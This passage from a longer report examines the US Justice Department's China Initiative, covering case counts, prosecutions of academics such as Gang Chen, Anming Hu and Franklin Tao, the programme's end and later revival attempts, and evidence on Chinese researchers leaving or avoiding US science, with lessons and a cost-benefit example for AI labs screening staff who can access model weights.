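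The first case matched these aims. On launch day, the department announced the indictment of Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company, and UMC, a Taiwanese company, on charges of stealing trade secrets from the American memory-chip maker Micron, as reported in VOA's *Justice Department Ramping Up Fight Against Chinese Espionage* (2018). UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. A judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024.

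The Justice Department never defined what made a case part of the initiative. FBI offices and federal prosecutors around the country found their own leads through company complaints, tips from colleagues, border searches and agents' online reading. Science agencies supplied more leads because they had begun asking universities about grant holders who had not reported Chinese jobs or funding.

Cases of this last kind, known as research-integrity cases, grew from none of the initiative's new cases in 2018 to 16 of the 31 announced in 2020, according to MIT Technology Review. Andrew Lelling, the US attorney in Boston until early 2021, said there were many disclosure cases because espionage cases take longer to investigate. An agent can start a disclosure case by comparing a grant form with a Chinese university's website. To prove theft, prosecutors have to show that someone took a secret, and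 for economic espionage they also need the proof of intent that was missing in Linwei Ding's case. Lelling wrote in December 2021 that the initiative had lost its focus and that the department should close parts of it.

### How many cases, and against whom

MIT Technology Review published the fullest count that month. Its three reporters used Justice Department announcements, court records and interviews, according to The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*. They found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, some of them companies. Nineteen cases (25 percent) included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both espionage for a foreign government and ordinary theft of trade secrets. Another 23 (30 percent) concerned research integrity.

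The department gave the reporters much lower figures. A spokesman said the department had brought or resolved nine economic espionage cases and seven trade-secret cases linked to China since November 2018, along with 12 matters involving fraud against universities or funders. Bloomberg News made a third count from about 50 indictments on the department's web page.

| Count, late 2021 | What it covers | Espionage or trade-secret theft | Undisclosed academic ties |
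|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review | 77 cases linked to the initiative, including some that the department had removed from its page | 19 cases | 23 cases |
| Justice Department spokesman | Matters "brought or resolved" since November 2018 | 16 cases | 12 matters |
| Bloomberg News | About 50 indictments on the department's page | 20 percent (economic espionage only) | 38 percent |

The first two counts are nearly the same for theft but differ by a factor of two for academics, probably in part because the department used a narrower category. The department also changed its list two days after the reporters asked for comment, adding some cases and removing 39 defendants, including people whose prosecutions had failed.

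About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been found guilty by then. AAJA Voices' *It won't take long until it's my turn* reports the same result as about 75 percent of cases without a conviction. Many cases were still open, and some defendants, such as alleged hackers living in China, will probably never face an American court, so this figure is not a failure rate. The results for academics are more telling. Bloomberg found that prosecutors had dropped nearly half of the cases over undisclosed ties, and that none of those defendants was accused of spying. Using the MIT database, The Wire China reported that prosecutors had indicted about 20 academics based in the United States and formally accused only one of stealing secrets.

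Undisclosed affiliations were the basis for most of the China Initiative's indictments of academics, but not for most of its indictments overall. Critics sometimes overstated their share. WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists* quotes Johanna Chao Kreilick, president of the Union of Concerned Scientists, as saying that "the bulk of the indictments" were over undisclosed affiliations.

Of the 148 people in the database, 130 (88 percent) were of Chinese heritage. A programme about China would have produced a high share even if every investigator had been fair, because Chinese agencies employ Chinese officers and often recruit people who speak the language. Measuring bias would require knowing how often investigators looked into researchers with unreported ties to other countries, such as Germany, and what they did when they found them. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

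### Gang Chen

Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was born in China and is an American citizen. The FBI arrested him in January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of leaving Chinese affiliations off an application for an Energy Department grant and failing to report a Chinese bank account. They also cited about $19 million from a university in Shenzhen, which MIT's president said was for an agreement between the two universities and had not gone to Chen personally.

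Lelling, who announced the charges, said the case was about loyalty to China as well as greed. But the grant charge depended on Chen having withheld something the Energy Department required him to report. Department officials told prosecutors that the form had not required him to list those affiliations at the time, and that knowing about them would not have changed the decision to fund him. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022, a year after the arrest, though they could have asked the department about the form before arresting him.

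### Anming Hu

Hu, a Canadian citizen born in China, taught nanotechnology at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville. An FBI agent opened an inquiry after finding signs online that he had taken part in a Chinese talent programme. Agents watched Hu and his son, a student, for well over a year without finding any spying. At trial the agent admitted that he had falsely linked Hu to the Chinese military and had used false information to put him on a no-fly list.

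Prosecutors charged Hu instead with hiding a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology from NASA, which had funded some of his work. A law forbids NASA to fund joint projects with China or Chinese institutions. The University of Tennessee had told its staff that this ban did not apply to its faculty, so a professor could easily have believed he was following the rules.

The jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in June 2021. Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu that September (Samson, 2026, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*). There was no second trial, although The China Project says Hu was acquitted at one. Varlan found no evidence that Hu had meant to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for. The prosecutors had inferred an intent to cheat from an unreported job, without evidence connecting the two.

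### Franklin Tao

The case of Feng "Franklin" Tao is more awkward for critics of the programme, because the evidence suggested that he had concealed something. In 2019, prosecutors accused Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, of hiding a full-time post at Fuzhou University while he worked on American grants. According to his lawyers, the original tip came from a visiting scholar who was angry about authorship credit and had demanded $300,000 from Tao.

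A jury convicted Tao in April 2022 of three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. Judge Julie Robinson threw out the fraud counts that September. She thought he had been deceptive about Fuzhou but had not cheated the funders or the university out of money, because the funders had received the research they paid for and the university had received his work. She sentenced him to the time he had already served. In July 2024 an appeals court voted two to one to overturn the last count, because his statement was on a university form and could not have influenced any grant decision. By then he had lost his job and had been fighting the charges for almost five years.

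Civil-liberties lawyers Gorski and Toomey (2021) argued before the trial that the cases against Tao and Hu turned employment and administrative matters into crimes. The courts came close to agreeing. But a university may still discipline a professor who conceals a second full-time job, and a lab could reasonably dismiss a researcher for doing so.

### The convictions that defenders cite

Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to obtain jet-engine secrets from GE Aviation by inviting one of its engineers to China. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018. A jury convicted him in November 2021, and he received a 20-year sentence a year later. The Justice Department listed the case under the China Initiative, although the initiative began seven months after his arrest.

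Ji Chaoqun, who worked for Xu, has an even weaker connection to the programme. The FBI arrested him in September 2018, also before the launch, and a jury convicted him in September 2022, after the programme had closed. He had come to Chicago as a student and then joined the US Army Reserve. His task was to buy commercial background reports on eight people, mostly engineers and scientists whom Chinese intelligence might try to recruit. When the army asked on its security questionnaire whether he had been in contact with a foreign government, he said no, and that lie led to one of his convictions. The question had not kept him out. (Both men returned to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.)

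A better example for the programme's defenders is Xiaorong You, a chemist whom prosecutors charged in February 2019. She had worked for Coca-Cola and then Eastman Chemical, and she copied secret formulas for the coatings inside drink cans to start a business in China. She had also applied to a Chinese talent programme. A jury convicted her of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in 2021, and an appeals court upheld the convictions. The copied files proved the theft, though the application might have suggested a motive.

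Some researchers also hid their ties deliberately. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese heritage, lied to federal investigators about a talent-programme contract with a university in Wuhan that promised him up to $50,000 a month. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to investigators and of tax and bank-reporting offences. Prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on secrets.

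### Why Olsen ended it

Matthew Olsen took charge of the department's National Security Division in November 2021 and reviewed the initiative over the next three months. He announced its end on February 23, 2022, in a speech published as *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022). He said that grouping cases under the name of one country had helped create the harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China, or viewed people with family ties there differently. He was also concerned that the prosecutions were discouraging scientists from working in the United States.

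Olsen said he found no sign of bias in the department's decisions to prosecute. Even if he was right, bias could still have affected whom agents investigated, since prosecutors can treat every case fairly when most of the suspects agents refer to them have Chinese names. The department also reviewed itself and published no data that outsiders could use to check his finding.

Olsen promised closer supervision from Washington in future grant cases. Prosecutors would look for evidence that an omission was intentional and mattered to the funder, and that the case had some connection to national or economic security. They could leave lesser matters to civil or administrative penalties. Under this test, prosecutors should not have brought the case against Chen.

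The Justice Department replaced the initiative with a broader strategy covering China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ drops Trump-era ‘China Initiative’ but remains focused on nation-state threats*. ASEE Prism (2022), an engineering educators' magazine, described the change as a return to the original emphasis on espionage and trade-secret theft. By then the name had become such a liability that prosecutors in two cases asked judges to keep it out of the courtroom. Some critics thought little else had changed, and Tao's trial went ahead the next month.

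### The case for bringing it back

The House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-272*, from 2025, called the closure of the China Initiative "deeply irresponsible". The committee relied on Justice Department figures showing that about 80 percent of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60 percent of all trade-secret cases had at least some connection to China.

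These figures are a good argument for having prosecutors who read Chinese and know how Chinese intelligence works, but not for prosecuting professors over grant forms, since they don't cover such cases. They also reflect what prosecutors alleged and, in part, where investigators were looking. Theft cases continued after the programme ended, as the 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding shows. Supporters would need to show that the department now misses thieves whom the initiative would have caught, and the committee gave no evidence of this.

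Members of Congress have tried several times to restore the China Initiative. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to create a similar "CCP (Chinese Communist Party) Initiative", but the Senate did not take it up. In 2025 the House appropriations committee directed the Justice Department to create an office to counter Chinese espionage and influence in business, research and academia. The committee approved the accompanying spending bill by 34 votes to 28, according to NextShark's *Trump's China Initiative could soon make a comeback*. Stop AAPI Hate's *Letter to Congress* (2025) objected that such an office would target scholars and scientists. Chu and Hirono, two Democratic members of Congress, pointed out in their own letter that Congress had rejected similar wording in each of the previous two fiscal years.

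Congress again rejected a revival of the China Initiative. The final spending package, which the House passed on January 8, 2026, does not direct anyone to re-establish the initiative, according to Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026).

Congress may reconsider restoring the China Initiative in the budget for fiscal year 2027. The House committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 in May. Its announcement, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (House Appropriations Committee, 2026), does not mention the initiative, but the report accompanying the bill still might, since that is where the committee put its earlier order. A copy of the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft (2026), stamped November 12, is marked as still in preparation for markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. As of late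 2026, restoration is still only a proposal. A narrower bill, the SIRA Act, would bar federally funded research collaborations with organisations on government restricted lists, according to Financial Express' *What is the SIRA Act*. Scientists would then know in advance which collaborations were prohibited.

The Justice Department doesn't need Congress to restart the initiative, since Sessions created the first one without a new law. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, told a panel in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0" (Samson, 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). Fisher defended Gang Chen, so he knows such cases well but is hardly neutral. He added that most of the investigations had not led to charges, which makes his claim difficult to test from court records.

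### Lessons for an employer

A lab that finds an unreported tie has reason to ask about it, but how strong a reason depends on how clear the lab's form was. In the earlier example, finding a concealed foreign contract multiplied the odds that an applicant was an insider by 20. If the form is so vague that 10 percent of honest applicants and 25 percent of insiders leave such a contract out, the same discovery multiplies the odds by only 2.5, from 1:499 to about 1:200.

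Vague questions also caused trouble for the Justice Department. In July 2021 prosecutors dropped visa-fraud charges against five Chinese researchers accused of hiding military ties. FBI analysts had doubted whether the visa form's question about military service was clear to scientists who worked at military universities and hospitals. A lab that asks about "foreign affiliations" should say whether the term includes unpaid lectures and shared grants or only jobs. It should also keep a copy of the version of the form each candidate filled in, because Chen's case depended on what a particular form required in a particular year.

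Ordinary collaboration can look suspicious to someone who doesn't know the field. In 2015, before the initiative began, prosecutors accused Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, of sharing the design of a pocket heater with colleagues in China. They withdrew the charges after other physicists, including an inventor of the heater, explained that his emails concerned a different device. An AI lab is better placed than the FBI was to judge such contacts, because it employs people who can read the candidate's code and papers. If a security officer sees that a candidate sent training results to a co-author in Beijing, the officer should ask one of those employees whether the results were secret or already published.

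Naming an investigation after a country also influences whose files people open, so a lab with a "China risk" team will find mostly problems involving China. The lab can easily check for this by reviewing a random sample of disclosure forms from all its staff. If people with second jobs in Toronto forget to report them as often as people with second jobs in Shanghai, the lab has a problem with its paperwork. The lab should also be careful how it evaluates the security team, because a team that has to show results will be tempted, as prosecutors may have been, to pursue the violations that are easiest to prove.

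People also need a way to correct mistakes before anyone acts on them. The officials who could have cleared Chen worked for the agency he had supposedly deceived, and Hu's university could have explained its advice about NASA's rule. A lab should ask the employee about the specific fact, ask whoever wrote the relevant rule what it required, and have someone outside the original inquiry make the decision. If the finding turns out to be wrong, the lab has to send a correction to everyone who received it. The FBI agent had told the university his false claim about Hu, and Hu was out of his job until 2022.

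### Where the comparison fails

A lab cannot imprison anyone, and it doesn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt to move a researcher to another project. It may also care about conduct that isn't a crime. The courts decided that Tao had not defrauded his funders over his post in Fuzhou, but an employer would still want to know where its engineer was working and who owned the results. A lab that waited for the kind of evidence that convicted Xiaorong You would usually act too late, after the files had gone.

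A professor charged with a crime has protections that a rejected job applicant lacks. Chen, Hu and Tao knew the charges against them and had lawyers. The agent in Hu's case admitted his false statements because a defence lawyer questioned him under oath. The same statements might have stayed in a company's security file for years, and Hu would have known only that he had not got the job.

Court cases are also public, which let reporters count the initiative's failures. No one can make a similar database of researchers whom labs have turned away on security grounds. A lab will seldom discover that it wrongly rejected someone, because that person goes to work elsewhere and never has the chance to prove the lab wrong. The nearest substitute for a public record is to have an independent reviewer reread a sample of old refusals each year, with names and countries removed where possible, and judge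 whether the evidence supported them.

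## Effects on recruiting and keeping researchers

Suspicion has probably cost the United States some Chinese scientists, but most of the leading Chinese AI researchers who were already there have stayed. There is better evidence of two less visible losses: students who choose another country, and scientists who stay but drop some of their work. The available studies mostly cover universities, and they measure reactions to government investigations and political hostility. No one seems to have measured how many people a company loses through its own security screening.

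### Researchers who leave

The most quoted departure figures come from *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a preprint that *PNAS* published in 2023. They searched publication records for authors with Chinese surnames who began their careers at American institutions and later published only from abroad. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports the published version's total of 19,955 departures from 2010 to 2021, with the yearly number rising from 900 to 2,621. Departures rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began in 2018, and by 2021 two-thirds of those leaving went to China.

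The main weakness of this count is that it has no comparison group, and departures had been rising for years before 2018. The preprint lists moves to China by field, which allows a rough check. In engineering and computer science, which includes AI, 77 people moved in 2010, 196 in 2018 and 298 in 2021. If the pre-2018 growth had continued, 241 people would have moved in 2021 assuming the same increase in number each year, or 278 assuming the same percentage increase. Between 20 and 57 more people therefore moved that year than the earlier trend implied, and the pandemic may explain part of the difference.

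Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 university researchers of Chinese origin between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. The survey had no comparison group and left out people working in industry. Xie and colleagues warn that it may exaggerate the harm because people who felt affected by the China Initiative may have been more likely to take part. They add that respondents knew the survey's purpose and may have answered to fit it.

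Whether researchers are considering leaving is also a poor predictor of whether they will leave. In March 2025, the journal *Nature* surveyed more than 1,600 researchers in the United States, and about 75 percent said they were considering leaving because of the Trump administration's effect on research, according to the Japanese research institute RIETI.

The best evidence on AI comes from Sheehan and Zhuang, who looked up 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who had worked at US institutions and published at NeurIPS in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still at US institutions, 10 were in China and three were elsewhere. In the past, about 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came for doctorates stayed long term, so political tension does not seem to have changed the rate much. But the sample is small, and even if it was random, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from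 79 to 92 percent. The study also has no comparison group.

The ten who went to China were unusually accomplished. Two founded companies, two took leading posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at top universities. One of the companies is Yang Zhilin's Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models many American start-ups now use. A lab that counted only departures would miss most of this loss.

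Some researchers leave the United States in any political climate. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks people of all nationalities who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 1980 and 2019. About 10 percent left within five years and 25 percent within 15, and these rates have been fairly stable for decades. Among those with AI-related doctorates, between 20 and 30 percent left within 15 years. The study covers only graduates who kept publishing, so it misses many who joined companies and stopped publishing.

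Data on who currently works in the United States are harder to interpret because they omit people who have left. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) found that about half of 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States had started after 2018, and treated this as a sign that older colleagues had left. Heavy hiring of young professors would produce the same figure.

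News reports in 2026 have been more alarming than the data. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reported in September that more than a dozen prominent Chinese scientists had left American posts for China that year. It also cited a study that counted 31 scientists returning to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. According to the Stanford center's summary, *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, the study used selective journals in chemistry, physics, the life sciences and general science, so it provides little evidence about AI. It also counts returns from every country, and its data end two years before Trump's re-election.

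### Researchers who never come

The United States may lose more from students choosing another country than from researchers leaving. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used CVs from ORCID, a public registry of researchers, to study 129,223 people who began doctorates between 2008 and 2019. It compared ethnically Chinese students with a control group before and after 2016, when relations between the United States and China began to worsen. Ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme. In a second sample, of 50,890 graduates of US institutions, ethnically Chinese graduates became 4 percent less likely to stay in the country.

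In 2005–2015, 87 percent of Chinese doctoral graduates said they intended to stay in the United States. If 1,000 Chinese students had enrolled and that share had stayed, the country would have gained 870 scientists. With the declines in both enrollment and the share who stay, it gains about 710. Of the 160 it loses, about 130 never came and only 30 left after graduating.

Many of the missing students went to other English-speaking countries. This is useful evidence about motive, because better Chinese universities would explain why students stayed at home but not why they chose Britain or Australia. However, the study is a working paper without peer review, its ethnicity data are guesses based on names, and its sample includes only people who posted their CVs. It covers only students who started by 2019, so it can't show what new graduates are choosing in 2026.

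More recent evidence is consistent with a shrinking supply of researchers from China. Udesky (2026) reported that the number of China's elite scientists who have been trained abroad is falling, and that most have spent their whole careers in China. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, the share of NeurIPS authors working at US institutions fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent. But Chinese universities were quickly expanding their AI research in those years, which would have changed the shares even if just as many students had gone to the US.

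DeepSeek became one of China's leading AI companies while relying heavily on researchers trained in China. The Hoover Institution traced the careers of 271 of its researchers in 2026 and found that 145 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70 percent ended up in China. The 70 percent figure doesn't indicate how many Chinese researchers return overall, because people who helped build a Chinese company's models are more likely to live in China.

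### Researchers who stay but change their work

Scientists can also stay in America and avoid work that might draw an investigation. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied the inquiries that the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began in 2018. They compared 35,140 life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had published with colleagues in other foreign countries but not in China. After 2018, the first group's output of biomedical papers fell by about 2 percent relative to the second group's, and citations to those papers fell by about 10 percent.

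The known NIH inquiries involved only 214 scientists, so most of the people whose work suffered were never under investigation. Few moved abroad. Several of the 12 scientists interviewed said they had become reluctant to start projects with Chinese colleagues and had changed topics as a result. The drop in citations is harder to interpret, because other scientists may have become less willing to cite these papers, whatever their quality. Pandemic restrictions in China could also have hurt the first group more, although its decline began in 2019.

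*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures the change of topics more directly. It matches 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese co-authors to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries. The group with Chinese co-authors later received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the other group and moved further from its earlier topics. Changing topics reduced the loss of funding for many of them, but not for scientists of Asian descent, junior scientists or those in the most sensitive fields.

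By the end of 2021, 92 percent of this group were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the other. Some of the difference may come from people who joined companies and stopped writing papers, which a frontier lab probably wouldn't consider a loss. The study also can't show whether funding agencies turned these scientists down more often or whether they stopped applying. The survey by Xie and colleagues suggests that some stopped. Among respondents who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more, and 84 percent of those feared legal liability for mistakes on the forms.

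The equivalent at a lab would be an engineer who turns down a job on the team that looks after the model weights because she doesn't want to fill in its questionnaire. Her manager might never learn why. In a study of private companies cited by Flynn and colleagues, Sim and Hong (2025) found instead that the tensions increased workplace effort among highly skilled Chinese immigrants. These employees may have worked harder because they felt less secure, so high productivity among a lab's foreign-born researchers wouldn't prove that they are content.

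### Suspicion, pay and other causes

Pay, promotion prospects, the economy and visa rules also affect whether researchers stay in America. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Times Higher Education that Silicon Valley often pays two or three times as much as China's large technology companies, but that some Chinese researchers leave because they see little chance of promotion in America. Yarrow and Li found that China's weak economy and America's strong job market encouraged Chinese graduate students to stay, while visa rules made them worry about long periods away from their families.

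Chinese laboratories have also become much better places to work. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, China offered few opportunities to work at the frontier of AI ten years ago and offers many now. The state adds money through recruitment schemes, including Qiming, which Just Security describes as active. Beijing has also approached leading foreign researchers with no ties to China.

An earlier scheme, Young Thousand Talents, offered scientists abroad income subsidies and start-up grants. The Stanford center's *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program* describes a study of 399 people who accepted between 2011 and 2013 and 73 who refused. (Physics World gives the first number as 339.) Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* reports that those who accepted went on to be 27 percent more productive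 than scientists with Chinese surnames who had stayed overseas. The recruits were already among the more productive young scientists, so the grants may not explain the whole difference. But they moved before the China Initiative existed, which shows that money and their own laboratory can be enough to attract scientists.

Flynn and colleagues made the most serious attempt to separate the effect of hostility from these other causes. They point out that earlier research found no rise in student visa refusals that could explain the fall in enrolment. Enrolment fell more at universities in Republican-leaning states, and the effects reached ethnically Chinese scientists with no professional ties to China. This is fairly good evidence that people were reacting to a hostile atmosphere. However, many of the effects began around 2016, two years before the China Initiative, which weakens the case against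 that programme in particular.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of an employer's own checks. A questionnaire that everyone on a sensitive team fills in might bother a Chinese researcher far less than an FBI investigation of a professor she knows. If only Chinese staff received it, it might bother her more than the investigation, because it would come from the people she works with. A lab could measure the effect by introducing new checks one team at a time and comparing resignations and accepted offers across teams.

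### The security cost of losing people

A lab that drives out a researcher for fear of leaks may cause one, because she takes what she knows with her. Shvadron and colleagues measured part of this effect using patents that cite the work of American-trained scientists who left the country. American patent owners account for about 70 percent of citations to what these scientists published before leaving and 50 percent of citations to what they published afterwards. The new country's share rises from 2 to 10 percent, so American patent owners still cite the later work five times as often as patent owners there do.

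These figures cover published science, but a lab's most valuable knowledge is unpublished. An engineer who has watched ten training runs fail knows which ideas not to try, and she still knows this after she leaves, even if she signed a confidentiality agreement. Lee calls this tacit knowledge and considers it the main strategic worry about departures. Nobody seems to have measured how much of it moves from American labs to Chinese ones.

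Suspicion may also make the remaining staff less willing to report approaches from foreign officials or recruiters. No study appears to have tested this. The closest evidence is researchers' fear of grant forms, since someone who expects an honest mistake to end her career has a reason to say as little as possible. In the same survey, 31 percent named being reported to the American or Chinese government as a reason for feeling unsafe. A lab could reasonably worry about losing such reports, but it cannot estimate how many it would lose.

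### The case for accepting some losses

Supporters of strict rules can accept these findings and still think the rules are worth the losses. A lab may spend billions of dollars on a model, and whoever steals the weights gets it for almost nothing. The lab can pay to replace a researcher, but it can't recall stolen weights. A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date, while an insider who stays can keep supplying new secrets for years.

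They can also point out that 87 of the 100 researchers in the Carnegie study stayed through the China Initiative. People seem to put up with much suspicion when the work and the pay are good. Few jobs require the ability to copy the weights, so a researcher the lab keeps out of those jobs can still do nearly everything else.

Some departures help China less than headlines suggest. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* argues that China also benefits from scientists who stay abroad, because they are more productive there and can support Chinese research from a distance. If so, keeping a researcher in the United States doesn't prevent her from helping China.

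These are good arguments for strict rules on a small number of jobs, but much weaker ones for restricting everyone from one country. The 87 researchers stayed when they could still do their work, and might have left if their employers had taken it away. A rule's drawbacks also grow with the number of people it covers, while much of its benefit comes from covering the few who can access the weights.

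### Twenty roles or every Chinese national

All the figures in this example are assumed. A lab has 2,000 staff, including 200 Chinese nationals. Twenty roles, four of them held by Chinese nationals, allow someone to copy the weights. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that someone in those roles steals the weights. A theft would cost $3 billion, so the expected loss is $30 million a year. Each researcher who quits or turns down an offer costs the lab $2 million in hiring and delay.

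The lab considers three rules. The first requires everyone in the 20 roles to pass a detailed review, which removes 40 percent of the risk and leads one person to quit. The second bars Chinese nationals from the 20 roles, and two of the four who hold those roles quit. The third bars all Chinese nationals from every unreleased model, after which 30 quit and ten candidates turn down offers. To favour the bans, suppose that the four Chinese nationals in the 20 roles account for half the risk and that their replacements add none.

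| Rule | People covered | People lost | Cost of losing them | Expected theft loss avoided | Balance in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everyone in the 20 roles | 20 | 1 | $2 million | $12 million | +$10 million |
| Bar Chinese nationals from the 20 roles | 4 | 2 | $4 million | $15 million | +$11 million |
| Bar Chinese nationals from all unreleased models | 200 | 40 | $80 million | $15 million | −$65 million |

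The figures for the two small rules are almost equal and far too rough to favor either rule. The review is safer because the ban would probably be unlawful without a government requirement and would miss an insider of another nationality.

The third rule could still pay for itself by preventing thefts of other secrets, since it also covers the 196 Chinese nationals who can't copy the weights. To match the review, it would have to prevent another $75 million in losses a year. If each stolen training method costs the lab $100 million, the rule would have to prevent three such thefts every four years.

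This result depends heavily on how many people the lab loses. If it lost only four people to the widest ban instead of 40, the balance would be +$7 million, and preventing one $100 million theft every 33 years would make up the difference. The number of people lost can't be taken from any of the studies, because none followed staff whose employer had shut them out of their work.

The June 2026 order to Anthropic came closest to testing such a ban, though it covered foreign persons of every nationality and lasted less than three weeks. There appears to be no published evidence on whether anyone resigned or turned down a job because of it. Just Security warns that restrictions of this kind will push researchers abroad, but gives no departure figures. Publication records will be slow to show any effect, because a researcher who left in July won't be counted until they publish from a new address.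 Anthropic could check much sooner by comparing how many candidates on visas accepted its offers before and after June.
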